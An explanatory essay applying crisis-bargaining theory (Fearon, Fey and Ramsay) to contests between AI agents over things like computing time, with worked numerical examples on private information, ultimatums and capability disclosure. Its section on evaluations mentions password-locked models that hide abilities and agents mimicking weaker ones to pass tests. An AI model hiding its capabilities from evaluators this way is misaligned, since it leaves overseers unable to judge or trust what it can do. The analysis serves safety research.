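# Uncertainty about capability and uncertainty about resolve in conflicts between AI agents

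## What is the difference between capability and resolve?

Two agents that want the same thing can divide it or fight over it. What each will settle for depends on what it expects from a fight, which depends in turn on its opponent's capability and resolve. Capability is whatever determines an agent's chance of winning. Resolve is how much loss and risk an agent will accept to get its way. A weak agent may be willing to lose a great deal to get what it wants, so an opponent that has learned its capability or its resolve can still be badly wrong about the other.

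Political scientists use this distinction to explain wars between states, and researchers have since applied it to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals on their own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of many such systems interacting, counts uncertainty about others' capabilities and objectives among the causes of costly and avoidable conflict. The survey argues that general progress in AI may not solve this problem, because it comes from strategic incentives rather than a lack of skill. The word "contest" covers any fight over something both sides want, by any means that destroys value, such as sabotage, hacking, or a mutual blockade in which neither side can use the thing in dispute.

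### The bargaining model

The standard model comes from Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which set it out for disputes between states. Agents A and B both want a prize worth 1, which they can split in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB. The expected value of fighting is therefore p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B.

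These two numbers are the agents' reservation values, the smallest share each would accept instead of a contest. Because A can only have what B does not keep, B's reservation value limits A's share to p + cB. Any division that gives A more than p − cA and less than p + cB leaves both sides better off than fighting would, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. The width of the range is cA + cB, equal to the amount that a contest would destroy.

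Suppose two AI agents, A and B, work for different owners and dispute a block of computing time. A would win a contest with probability 0.6. Each side would lose 0.05 of the block's value through interrupted jobs, damaged data and machines diverted to attack and defence. Fighting is therefore worth 0.55 to A and 0.35 to B, so both would do better to divide the hours, with A getting between 0.55 and 0.65 of them.

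Fearon's result that such a range always exists depends on three assumptions. First, there must be some true value of p, even if the sides don't know it. Second, the prize must divide finely, or the sides must be able to make up the difference with payments or a lottery. Third, neither side may prefer to gamble, so each must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of getting all or nothing. Computing hours divide easily, but the assumption about gambling is less safe for AI agents.

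### What moves when capability or resolve changes

Resolve enters the formulas through B's cost, cB, which appears only in B's payoff from fighting, while capability enters through the probability p, which appears in both payoffs.

| Case | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | A's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, both costs 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| B's cost rises to 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
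| p falls to 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

When B's cost rises, the range extends at one end. A could get more, but its prospects in a contest don't change. When p falls, the whole range shifts down and its width stays the same, because A's prospects worsen by as much as B's improve.

The same distinction applies to private information, which one side knows about itself and the other does not. If B's secret is its cost of fighting, learning it would help A judge how much to demand but would not change what fighting is worth to A. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, treat this as a case of private values, where one side's secret affects only its own payoff from a contest. If B's secret is its strength, A does not know its own reservation value until it learns what B knows. Values are then interdependent, meaning that one side's secret affects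 both payoffs, and Fey and Ramsay prove that this makes peace harder to guarantee.

Their example of uncertainty about resolve is the British Foreign Office in the 1930s, which was fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go to get territory. Their example of uncertainty about capability is Egypt and Syria before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. The two countries had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

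Among AI agents, capability could include computing power, skill at finding flaws in software, access to other systems, and allies. An opponent would struggle to turn any of these into a value for p. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and people, and points out that there is no obvious way to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. New kinds of fighting make p even harder to estimate, because the parties have no record of earlier contests to go by.

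### Why agents would fight at all

The model does not explain why the two sides would fight, which is the puzzle Fearon set out to solve. Fighting destroys something, so both sides would do better to agree on the same outcome without it, and both know this before they fight. The fact that each side expected to gain from fighting does not explain the choice, because a deal inside the bargaining range would have given each of them more.

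Part of Fearon's answer is private information. In the case of resolve, suppose A knows that p is 0.6 but not whether B's cost is 0.05 or 0.15, and A can make one demand that B must accept or fight. Demanding 0.65 is safe, because B accepts whichever cost it has (assuming B gives way when indifferent). Demanding 0.75 works only if B has the high cost; otherwise B fights and A gets 0.55 on average. If A puts the chance of the high cost at 60 percent, the higher demand is worth 0.67 to A and the safe one 0.65. A therefore makes the higher demand, which has a 40 percent chance of ending in a contest even though neither side has made a mistake. Fearon shows that this is the usual situation when the demanding side's own costs are not too large.

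Secrets about capability can do the same kind of damage. If A's private evidence puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while B's puts A's chance at 0.5, A wants at least 0.65 and B will concede at most 0.55. No division satisfies both. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate, so a disagreement of this sort has to come from something that one side knows and the other does not. (Shared ignorance, where both sides lack a fact and have the same estimate of it, opens no such gap.)

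Private information is only part of the answer, since the agents could tell each other what they know. Each also has a motive to misrepresent it. If A demands less whenever B announces that it will fight, B will announce this however much fighting would harm it, so A learns nothing from the announcement. Agents may also want to hide their capabilities, since one that reveals its plans or weak points may do worse if a contest follows.

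Fearon finds both problems in real wars. In July 1914, Russia failed to communicate its resolve. Its foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the Russo-Japanese war ten years earlier, the uncertainty was about capability. Russian leaders were almost sure that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew far more about its own reformed army, but if it had announced how good that army was, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

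Fearon's other main explanation is that the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which can happen even when no side has private information. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies both explanations to AGIs, AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level. It describes the relevant private information as an agent's willingness or ability to engage in conflict, that is, its resolve or capability.

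### What resolve could consist of in an AI agent

The model can represent resolve by a cost because cB is a relative cost, the damage B would suffer divided by the value B puts on the prize. Suppose a contest would do B a million dollars' worth of damage. If the computing capacity is worth 20 million dollars to B, then cB is 0.05. If it is worth only 5 million, cB is 0.2, and B would let A have up to 0.8 of the capacity before fighting. Because the damage is the same in both cases, an observer who counted only the machines at risk could not tell which of these agents it was facing.

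Because resolve is written as a ratio of damage to the value of the prize, A's uncertainty about the damage to B matters less when B is known to value the prize more. If A knows only that the damage would be between one and three million dollars, then cB lies between 0.05 and 0.15 when the prize is worth 20 million to B, and between 0.025 and 0.075 when it is worth 40 million. Malone and Spaniel (2021) show that higher valuations can make war less likely because they lead a state that is unsure of its opponent's material costs to make safer offers.

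An AI agent's goals determine both terms of the ratio. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may care little about territory or physical resources and a great deal about particular information or control over parts of the internet. They may also weigh damage differently than a person would. If an agent's goals give no weight to its own continued operation, shutdown is a loss to it only to the extent that it leaves a task unfinished, and that loss may be close to zero if another copy can finish the task. Such an agent would have a very low cB for a reason unrelated to its strength.

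Patience also affects resolve, because the costs of a contest often fall at once while the benefits arrive over time. If the capacity yields a million dollars a month and the contest does a million dollars' damage in the first week, an agent that counts twenty months of benefits has a relative cost of 0.05, and one that counts only five has a relative cost of 0.2. *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (2017) offers some support from experiments on public opinion about military interventions, in which people's attitudes to time and risk helped explain why some showed more resolve than others. The subjects were human, so the same pattern may not hold for AI systems. Patience can also discourage conflict when a fight today would harm later dealings. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites work in which caring more about future rewards improved cooperation in repeated dilemmas.

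Attitude to risk can eliminate the range as well as shift it, even when p and the physical damage stay the same. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of lecture notes that works through Fearon's formulas, writes the value of a share y as y raised to a power ρ (rho), with ρ above 1 for an agent that likes to gamble. If B has an exponent of 1.25 in the running example and its cost stays at 0.05 on this new scale, the least it will accept rises from 0.35 to about 0.43, which leaves A at most 0.57. At 1.5, B insists on nearly half and A still wants 0.55, so no deal is possible. The notes have an example with much higher costs, 0.2 on each side, in which the range still exists when both sides have an exponent of 1.5 but disappears when both have 2.

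Clifton adds spite and unforgivingness to the list. A spiteful agent takes some satisfaction in its opponent's losses, which partly offsets its own. If B counts every unit that A ends up with as half a unit lost to itself, the most it will concede to A falls from 0.65 to about 0.62. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. Clifton thinks the extreme forms are unlikely but that milder ones could arise. For instance, training that rewards agents for beating their opponents gives them a reason to harm those opponents even when they lose something too.

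### Where the two run together

Capability and resolve separate cleanly only if p stays fixed when resolve varies, and in a real contest an agent that cares more will often try harder. Fearon's list of things that affect the course of a war includes a population's willingness to keep fighting a long one, alongside weapons and tactics. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so that A wins with probability 0.6 when it commits six machines to the fight and B commits four. If B secretly values the prize more than A thinks and also commits six machines, p drops to 0.5, so B's private information about its values is also private information about A's chance of winning. Even if A's cost stays at 0.05, its reservation value falls from 0.55 to 0.45.

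Capabilities can also affect the costs of conflict. Better defences may both raise an agent's chance of winning and reduce its losses. Other capabilities have little effect on who wins. If B has a hidden means of wiping A's stored work, for example, cA might be 0.15 instead of 0.05 with p unchanged, and A's reservation value again falls to 0.45. This is a case of interdependent values even though it concerns costs, because B holds the secret and A would bear the loss.

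Fey and Ramsay separate the two cases by assuming that only costs are secret in one and only strength is secret in the other. Outside a model, it is sensible to classify a fact by how it affects each side's payoff from fighting, and one fact may need to be split between the two categories. If A discovers that B has spare machines, it learns that B could put more into a contest, which affects A's own prospects, and that each lost machine would matter less to B, which affects only how much B will concede.

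## Which kind of uncertainty makes peace harder to guarantee?

Uncertainty about capability makes peace harder to guarantee than uncertainty about resolve does. If the agents know how likely each is to win, and the only secret is how much a contest would harm them, there is always a way of negotiating that avoids a contest. If the secret is how strong one of them is, there may be no such way, especially when a contest would do little harm. Fey and Ramsay proved both results by considering all methods of negotiating at once.

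This generality matters because a model's outcome can depend on its rules. In the earlier example, A made a single demand, and B had to accept it or fight. The agents might do better by trading offers, talking first, or asking a mediator to propose a split. In most models of repeated offers, a side cannot start a war in a round when it is making the proposal. In *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) let either side fight in any round and found equilibria in which the sides always settle peacefully, provided the dissatisfied side is not too impatient. No law or custom fixes the rules for states in a crisis, and AI agents working for different owners may not have fixed rules either.

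### How one proof can cover every procedure

An agent may not know which of several possible versions of its opponent it faces, such as a B with low costs or a B with high costs. Game theorists call these versions types. Each agent knows its own type, and both agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, an assumption known as a common prior. In an equilibrium, no type of either agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

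Fey and Ramsay's main tool is the revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson set out in 1979. Suppose two agents have an equilibrium in some complicated negotiation, and they let a program negotiate for them. Each agent tells the program its type. The program works out how those two types would have acted in the original negotiation and gives the agents the resulting outcome. An agent that lied to the program would get an outcome it could have got in the original negotiation by acting like a different type. Because doing so would not have made it better off, it has no reason to lie to the program.

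Any outcome that agents can reach by bargaining, however elaborate, can therefore also be reached by a procedure in which they report their types and have no reason to lie. If no such procedure can guarantee peace, no form of bargaining can. Nobody has to build the program, which only reduces an endless list of possible negotiations to a manageable one.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate the principle with a short game. A can challenge B for the whole prize, B can give in or resist, and if B resists, A can back down or fight. Each side has either low costs or very high ones. In one equilibrium, A always challenges, B resists only if its costs are low, and A then fights only if its own costs are low. To replace this game, the program needs an outcome for each pair of reported costs. If B reports high costs, A gets the prize. If B reports low costs, B keeps the prize when A reports high costs, and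 the two fight when A reports low ones. A tells the truth because claiming high costs when its costs are low could leave B with the prize when A would rather fight, and claiming low costs when they are high could put A in a fight it would rather avoid.

Fey and Ramsay also require agreements to be voluntary. Either agent can reject a settlement and fight if it expects to do better that way, given what the offer has revealed about its opponent. This requirement suits states, since no court above them can enforce a deal, but it suits AI agents only if nobody can overrule them. An operator who controlled both agents could impose a split and prevent the contest, whatever each agent knew about the other.

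Now suppose that an equilibrium is always peaceful, meaning that no pair of types ever fights. Costs and strength affect an agent's payoff only if there is a contest, so an agent's type has no direct effect on what it gets. If a resolute B could expect 0.45 of the prize and an irresolute B only 0.35, the irresolute one would act resolute and get 0.45 too, with no risk of a fight. Every type of B must therefore expect the same share on average, although the actual share can vary with what A does. The same holds for A. Whether peace can be guaranteed then depends on whether some division is good enough for the most demanding type on each side.

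### When only the costs are secret

Suppose both agents know that A would win a fight with probability 0.6, but each agent's cost of fighting is known only to itself. An arbitrator could offer 0.6 of the prize to A and 0.4 to B, and refuse to consider any other split. Even if A would lose only a thousandth of the prize by fighting, it would expect 0.599 from a fight, so it accepts the offer. B accepts for the same reason, whatever its cost. The arbitrator does not need to know anything about the costs. Fey and Ramsay use this argument to prove that a peaceful procedure always exists when the probability of winning is known but the costs are not.

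They also show that if each side's cost might be as low as zero, an equilibrium that is always peaceful must give A an average share of p, its chance of winning a contest, and B an average share of 1 − p. If p is 0.6, an A with no costs would insist on at least 0.6 and a B with no costs on at least 0.4, which together use up the whole prize. If both sides are certain to bear some cost in a contest, the shares can differ somewhat from p and 1 − p.

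Fey and Ramsay used this result to answer a question about a game that nobody had solved. Leventoğlu and Tarar had suggested that their procedure would still have a peaceful equilibrium if both sides had secret costs, with a split at p, possibly after a delay. Fey and Ramsay confirmed that any such equilibrium must split the prize at p, but showed that there could be no delay, because waiting would make the prize worth less to both sides and the two shares would no longer add up to enough to keep both from fighting.

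An agent can profit from its resolve only under a procedure that sometimes leads to fighting. In any equilibrium of any procedure, a small increase in B's cost of fighting reduces B's expected payoff by the size of the increase times the probability that B fights. If peace is guaranteed, B's payoff therefore does not depend on its cost of fighting, and a very resolute B gets no more than an irresolute one.

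Fey and Ramsay prove a related result that holds even when agreements need not be voluntary. In every equilibrium, a type with lower costs of war runs at least as high a risk of war as a type with higher costs, and does at least as well overall. Several well-known models with different rules had already produced this pattern, and the proof shows that it comes from the incentive to misrepresent, whatever the rules are.

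### When strength is secret

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, studied a model in which a challenger makes a single demand. Only the opponent knows the probability of victory, so the challenger doesn't know the least its opponent will accept. Reed used the model to examine older theories about the balance of power, and argued that uncertainty is greatest, and conflict most likely, when two states are close to equal. Fey and Ramsay use it to illustrate what happens when strength is secret.

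Suppose B knows p, A's chance of winning, but A thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Both agents know that a contest would cost each of them 0.05. B is strongest when p is 0.4. It would then win with probability 0.6, so it will not accept less than 0.55. In an equilibrium that is always peaceful, every type of B must expect the same share, so every type must get at least 0.55, which leaves A with at most 0.45. But A's chance of winning is 0.6 on average, so fighting is worth 0.55 to it. A would rather fight, so no procedure can guarantee peace.

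In every case there is a deal that both agents would prefer to fighting. If p is 0.8, for instance, B would accept 0.15 and A would accept 0.75. But B would then always behave as if p were 0.4, the value for the strongest B. To keep the peace, A would have to give every B as much as the strongest one would require, even though the B it faces is usually weaker.

When B's costs of fighting are secret, this problem does not arise. A resolute B also insists on good terms, but A can offer every B what the most resolute one would demand and still do better than by fighting, because B's costs don't affect A's chances of winning. When B's strength is secret, A compares the deal with how it would expect to do against an average opponent, and the possibility that B is weak makes fighting more attractive.

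The same steps give a general rule. Let a be the lowest possible value of p and m its average. The strongest B needs 1 − a − cB, which leaves A with a + cB. A expects m − cA from fighting. Peace is possible for certain only if a + cB is at least m − cA, or

cA + cB ≥ m − a.

Fey and Ramsay prove that no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace if the total cost of fighting is below m − a, and that at least one can if the cost is at or above it. In the example m − a is 0.2, so the total cost of 0.1 is too low. If a contest cost each side 0.1, for a total of 0.2, an even split would work, because A and the strongest B would each expect 0.5 from fighting.

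When both agents have secrets about their strength, the threshold is the gap between the strongest A's estimate of p and the strongest B's. Suppose p equals 0.5, plus a hidden advantage for A, minus a hidden advantage for B, and each advantage is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The strongest A assumes that B has an average advantage of 0.1 and puts p at 0.6. The strongest B likewise assumes that A has an average advantage and puts p at 0.4, so each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning. Their expectations add up to 1.2, so a contest has to destroy at least 0.2 for any split to satisfy both. If A's advantage were public and only B's were secret, the threshold would be 0.1.

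It follows that peace is hardest to guarantee when the total cost of fighting is low. If two AI agents could fight over a valuable block of computing time at a total cost of 0.02, B's private knowledge of whether p was closer to 0.58 or 0.63 would be enough to prevent any guarantee of peace, because the total cost would be below the threshold of 0.025.

A third party can make up the difference with a subsidy. In the example with p between 0.4 and 0.8, the threshold exceeds the total cost of fighting by 0.1. If the third party adds 0.1 to the prize, each agent can receive 0.55, which is as much as A or the strongest B could expect from fighting. Fey and Ramsay have in mind a superpower or an international organisation, but a company that hosts both agents could do the same by offering extra computing time. Fey and Ramsay warn that the subsidy may have to be almost as large as the prize when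 the cost of fighting is low.

In other respects, secret strength works much like secret costs. A stronger type never does worse than a weaker one, and does better only if there is some risk of a contest. The pattern of fighting is a little less regular than with secret costs. The weakest types never fight and the strongest always do, but among the types in between, the risk of fighting does not have to rise steadily with strength. Any of these three groups can be empty.

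### A peaceful procedure may exist without being used

When the threshold is met, some procedure can guarantee peace, but the agents may be using a different one. Fey and Ramsay show this with Reed's model. When A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and p lies between 0.4 and 0.8, peace is guaranteed only if the total cost is at least 0.4, twice the threshold.

*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) works out A's best demand in a model of this kind. By asking for slightly more, A gains a little from every B that still accepts, but pushes one more type of B into fighting. A would have got p + cB from a deal with that type and gets p − cA from a contest, so it loses cA + cB, the total cost of the contest to both agents. The best demand balances these gains and losses. When p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, A ends up fighting every B for which p is below 0.8 minus the total cost.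 The table applies this rule, with the cost divided equally between the agents.

| Total cost of a contest | Could some procedure guarantee peace? | A's best single demand | Chance of a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.70 | 50% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.65 | 25% |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.60 | 0% |

If the average stays the same, less uncertainty makes peace easier to guarantee and a contest less likely. Suppose A learns that p is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the total cost is still 0.1. The threshold falls to 0.1, so a peaceful procedure now exists, and the chance of a contest after A's best demand falls from 75 to 50 percent. Fey reports that Reed also found that a smaller spread around a fixed average makes war less likely.

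Secret resolve can lead to contests in the same way, even though a peaceful procedure is always available. Let p be 0.6 and A's cost 0.05, and let B's cost be either 0.02 or 0.20 with even odds. The resolute B will accept as little as 0.38, and the irresolute B as little as 0.20. If A offers 0.38, both accept and A keeps 0.62. If A offers 0.20, the irresolute B accepts and A keeps 0.80, while the resolute B fights and A gets 0.55. The lower offer gives A 0.675 on average, which is more than 0.62, so A makes that offer and a contest follows half the time.

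A's extra 0.055 comes from B. The irresolute B loses 0.18 compared with the safe offer, and since A faces this type half the time, B loses 0.09 on average. The contests destroy the remaining 0.035.

*Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining* (Leventoğlu 2022) gives the point at which A would stop making the risky offer. That offer gains A 0.18 if B is irresolute and loses it 0.07 if B is resolute, so A plays safe only if it thinks B is at least 72 percent likely to be resolute. Leventoğlu's larger point is that a side able to choose the procedure will choose the one that gives it the most. An arbitrator who split the prize at p would give A only 0.60, so the arbitrator makes no difference if A can insist on making a final offer instead.

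A also cannot do better than an ultimatum by using a more elaborate procedure. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, prove this for the case in which only one side has a secret, whether about costs or about strength. All the types that settle for certain must get the same terms, since otherwise some of them would copy the others. Types that need more than this will fight. The result is the same as that of a single offer that the weaker types accept and the stronger ones refuse, so a long exchange of proposals cannot get B to reveal more than a well-chosen ultimatum would.

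If states choose their bargaining methods well, those that issue ultimatums should not go to war more often than those that bargain in other ways, because the best version of each method carries the same risk of war. Fey and Kenkel also looked at real crises and found no statistically significant relationship between ultimatums and war. This fits the theory, although a lack of data or differences between the crises could also hide a real effect.

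### How the two kinds of secret compare under an ultimatum

Uncertainty about capability and uncertainty about resolve can look the same if we consider only how often an ultimatum fails. In the last example, suppose instead that A knows B's cost is 0.02 but does not know whether p is 0.6 or 0.78, again with even odds. The strong B will accept 0.38 and the weak one 0.20, as before. A can offer 0.38 and keep 0.62 for certain, or offer 0.20 and get 0.80 if B accepts and 0.55 if B fights. The second offer is better for A on average, so A makes it, and half the time there is a contest.

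When B's cost was the secret, a split at 0.6 could have prevented the contest, because A and both types of B would have accepted it. If B's strength is secret instead, A's average chance of winning is 0.69 and fighting is worth 0.64 to it, but the strong B will not accept a split that gives A more than 0.62. The total cost of fighting, 0.07, is below the threshold of 0.09, so no mediator, arbitrator or sequence of offers could rule out a contest. Fey and Ramsay's theorem is about whether peace can be guaranteed, and it does not imply that contests happen more often when strength is secret.

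The two kinds of secret do lead to different behaviour when the agent that holds the secret also makes the offer. Suppose B knows its own cost, A does not, and B makes the offer. A will accept any offer worth at least 0.55 to it, whatever B's cost is, so B offers exactly 0.55 and they settle.

If A doesn't know how strong B is, it has to infer this from B's offer. Suppose A's chance of winning, p, is 0.4 against a strong B and 0.8 against a weak one, and a contest costs each side 0.05. A would accept 0.35 from a strong B but would want 0.75 from a weak one. If A always accepted 0.35, a weak B would offer 0.35 too. Leventoğlu shows that a strong B can separate itself from a weak one only by making an offer that A often refuses. In this example, A has to refuse the 0.35 offer 80 percent of the time so that a weak B does no better by bluffing than by offering 0.75 and keeping 0.25. If the two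 types are equally likely, the overall chance of a contest is 40 percent.

If A already thinks B is very likely to be strong (at least 80 percent in this example), both types of B do better by making the same moderate offer, which A accepts without learning whether B is strong. In Leventoğlu's model, the strong side therefore fights to prove its strength mainly when its opponent expects it to be weak.

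### Where the assumptions matter

The peaceful split under secret costs requires both agents to agree about p, which they do if they have a common prior and no secrets about strength. If they disagree and neither will give way, an arbitrator has no single value on which to base the split. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, which may estimate p in different ways. Peace could then fail because they disagree about capability, even if the dispute appears to be about resolve.

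The theorem also assumes that each agent knows its own type, so it does not cover cases where B is as unsure of B's strength as A is. And it assumes that an agent cannot prove its type. If a strong B could show its strength in a way that a weak B could not copy, A would no longer have to offer every B the same terms.

Fey and Ramsay treat secret costs and secret strength separately and leave the case of agents with both to later work. They also assume that one side's strength gives no clue to the other's, which may not hold for AI agents built on the same underlying model. A companion paper, *Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay 2008), covers cases where one side's private information does give a clue to the other's, as well as settlements that waste part of the prize. It also identifies conditions under which no procedure can guarantee peace.

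Another assumption is that one agent can start a contest alone. In some theories, war happens only if both sides choose to fight, and in earlier work Fey and Ramsay found one such model in which war never happens, even with private information about who would win. The assumption that one side is enough seems right for sabotage and hacking, since the target does not have to agree.

The theorem also assumes that every dispute ends in either a settlement or a full contest. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, allow for limited attacks too, such as a cyberattack on a single target. They give the example of Israel, which discovered in 2006 that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. Israel had a secret way to disrupt Syria's air defences, which would have helped it in a war. Standard models predict that a side with such an advantage is more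 likely to go to war, but Israel used the advantage in a limited airstrike on the reactor instead.

In one of Kenkel and Schram's numerical examples, a weak defender would get 0.05 from a limited attack and 0.10 from war, while a strong one would get 0.30 from a limited attack and 0.20 from war, so only the weak defender goes to war. In another example, strength helps in war but makes limited attacks less effective, and the strong defender gets 0.4 while the weak one gets 0.5. The rule that stronger types fight more and do better can therefore fail when agents have more options. The result depends on whether what makes an agent strong in war also makes it good at limited attacks. For AI agents, skill at finding software flaws could help with both.

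Agents may also be unsure what their opponent wants. In the standard model, both want as much of the prize as possible, and the only secret about values is how much each wants it. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* considers disputes over a policy in which the side making the proposal is unsure which policy its opponent prefers. War may then be impossible to avoid, but cheap talk, meaning statements that have no direct effect on either side's payoff, can sometimes secure peace. Such statements achieve nothing in the standard model, but agents with different goals may have less reason to lie, since telling the truth could reveal an arrangement that suits both.

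## What can a demonstration of capability prove?

When A doesn't know how strong B is, peace is hard to guarantee because a weak B can make the same claims as a strong one. The problem shrinks if a strong B can produce hard evidence, meaning evidence that an agent without the claimed property could not produce. For instance, B might carry out a difficult task while A watches, or let A inspect its machines.

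### Success proves more than failure

If B breaks into a test system that A built, A knows that B can do so, but A learns much less if B fails or declines to try. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that completing a task shows that an AI system can do it, while failing is not strong evidence that it can't. On one benchmark they describe, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the memory flaws of a certain kind. Other researchers then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. The model then exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try again.

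An agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists policy refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure failures among them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, having an ability, from performance, using it successfully. An agent may also hide its competence on purpose. *The Elicitation Game* describes language models trained to show an ability only when given a password.

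*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) models a tester as an agent that can tell some things apart and not others. If B can make every distinction that the tester can, B can work out how a less capable agent would answer and give those answers, and the tester will see no difference, however long it keeps testing. Passing a test therefore shows that B has at least a certain level of ability, but no test can show that B has no more than that. This means B cannot reassure A, through any demonstration, that it has no means of attack.

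A demonstration can mislead even as a lower bound on B's capability, because one success does not show that B succeeds reliably. An agent that manages a task one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If B shows A only the successful attempt, A should ask how many attempts B made.

### Why silence can give an agent away

Suppose B's chance of winning a contest is 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, all equally likely. B knows which it is and can prove it without using any resources, and A knows that B can. They settle by giving B a share equal to A's estimate of B's chance, so B gains by looking strong.

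If every type of B kept quiet, A's estimate would be the average, 0.4. The 0.6 type would do better to prove its strength and take 0.6. Once A expects this, a silent B must be one of the other four types, and A's estimate drops to 0.35. The 0.5 type then does better to disclose too, which lowers the estimate to 0.3. The 0.4 type discloses next, the estimate falls to 0.25, and so the 0.3 type also discloses. Only the 0.2 type has nothing to gain, and A takes silence to mean 0.2.

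Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a paper from the same year, analysed it for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Milgrom's salesman can hold back data or describe it vaguely, but cannot lie about it, and earns more when the buyer buys more. Milgrom proves that the salesman hides nothing relevant in any equilibrium in which the buyer takes every report into account. This is because the salesman can always prove the truth, and so never has to accept an estimate below it. The buyer's estimates are right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high.

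The argument still works if B can prove only a minimum chance of winning. If B shows that its chance is at least 0.4, A will conclude that it is exactly 0.4, because a stronger B would have demonstrated something harder. A can be equally sceptical of selected results. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data. If B can show A three test results out of ten, it shows the best three, and A assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three.

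When unravelling works, it removes the obstacle that Fey and Ramsay identified, because A knows which B it faces.

This depends on B getting a better deal when A thinks B is stronger. Suppose A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a contest would reduce each side's payoff by 0.05. If B proves that its chance of winning is 0.6, A will offer 0.55, which is what B would expect to get from fighting. A keeps the whole gain from avoiding a contest, so B has no positive reason to prove anything. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study situations of this kind, such as a buyer who could prove how much a product is worth to them before the seller names a price. They find that the equilibria range from full disclosure to none.

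Disclosure can also fail because B would lose too much by proving its strength. In an example using the first settlement rule, proof reduces B's payoff by 0.12 of the prize. If A expects the three weakest types to stay silent, it treats a silent B as a 0.3 type. The 0.4 type then gets 0.3 by staying silent but only 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28 by proving its strength, so it stays silent.

### When an agent may have nothing to show

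Unravelling also requires A to know that B has evidence. Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and Milgrom did not explore the case where the buyer can't tell. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to publish information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. Ali and colleagues note that Dye's work showed unravelling can fail when the audience is unsure whether there is any evidence to disclose.

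Suppose there is an even chance that B has no evidence. A silent B may then be hiding a bad result or have no result. In equilibrium, the 0.2 and 0.3 types stay silent even when they have evidence. Out of every 100 cases, 50 have no evidence and an average chance of winning of 0.4, 10 are 0.2 types with evidence, and 10 are 0.3 types with evidence. The average chance of winning over these 70 silent cases is about 0.357. The 0.3 type would rather be judged by this average than prove that its chance is 0.3, while the 0.4 type prefers to disclose.

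| Chance that B has evidence | Types that hide it | A's estimate of a silent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.39 |

The rarer evidence is, the less silence counts against B. (With certain evidence, the 0.2 type gets the same whether it speaks or not.)

An AI agent that has never measured its own ability is in the position of the B with no evidence. It has no result to disclose, so A cannot tell it apart from an agent that took the test and did badly, and its share falls from 0.4 to 0.357. It would still settle, because 0.357 is slightly more than the 0.35 it expects from a contest, given its own best estimate of a 0.4 chance of winning and a cost of 0.05.

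An agent B that cannot prove its strength is most dangerous when it privately knows it is strong. If B knows it has a 0.6 chance of winning, it expects 0.55 from a contest and would refuse an offer of 0.357.

### From a feat to a chance of winning

So far, we have assumed that B can prove its chance of winning directly. A real demonstration proves ability on a task, but the chance of winning also depends on the opponent, the resources each side commits, and the setting.

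If, as before, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, a demonstration might convince A that each of B's machines is worth two of A's. If A then commits six machines and B commits four, B's chance of winning is 8/14, or about 0.57. That chance falls to 0.4 if B can spare only two machines, or if A responds to B's four by committing twelve.

The same demonstration can therefore leave the two sides unable to agree. If B knows that it can spare four machines and A believes B can spare only two, B will want at least 0.52 of the prize and A will concede at most 0.45. They disagree because B has proved its skill but not how many machines it can spare.

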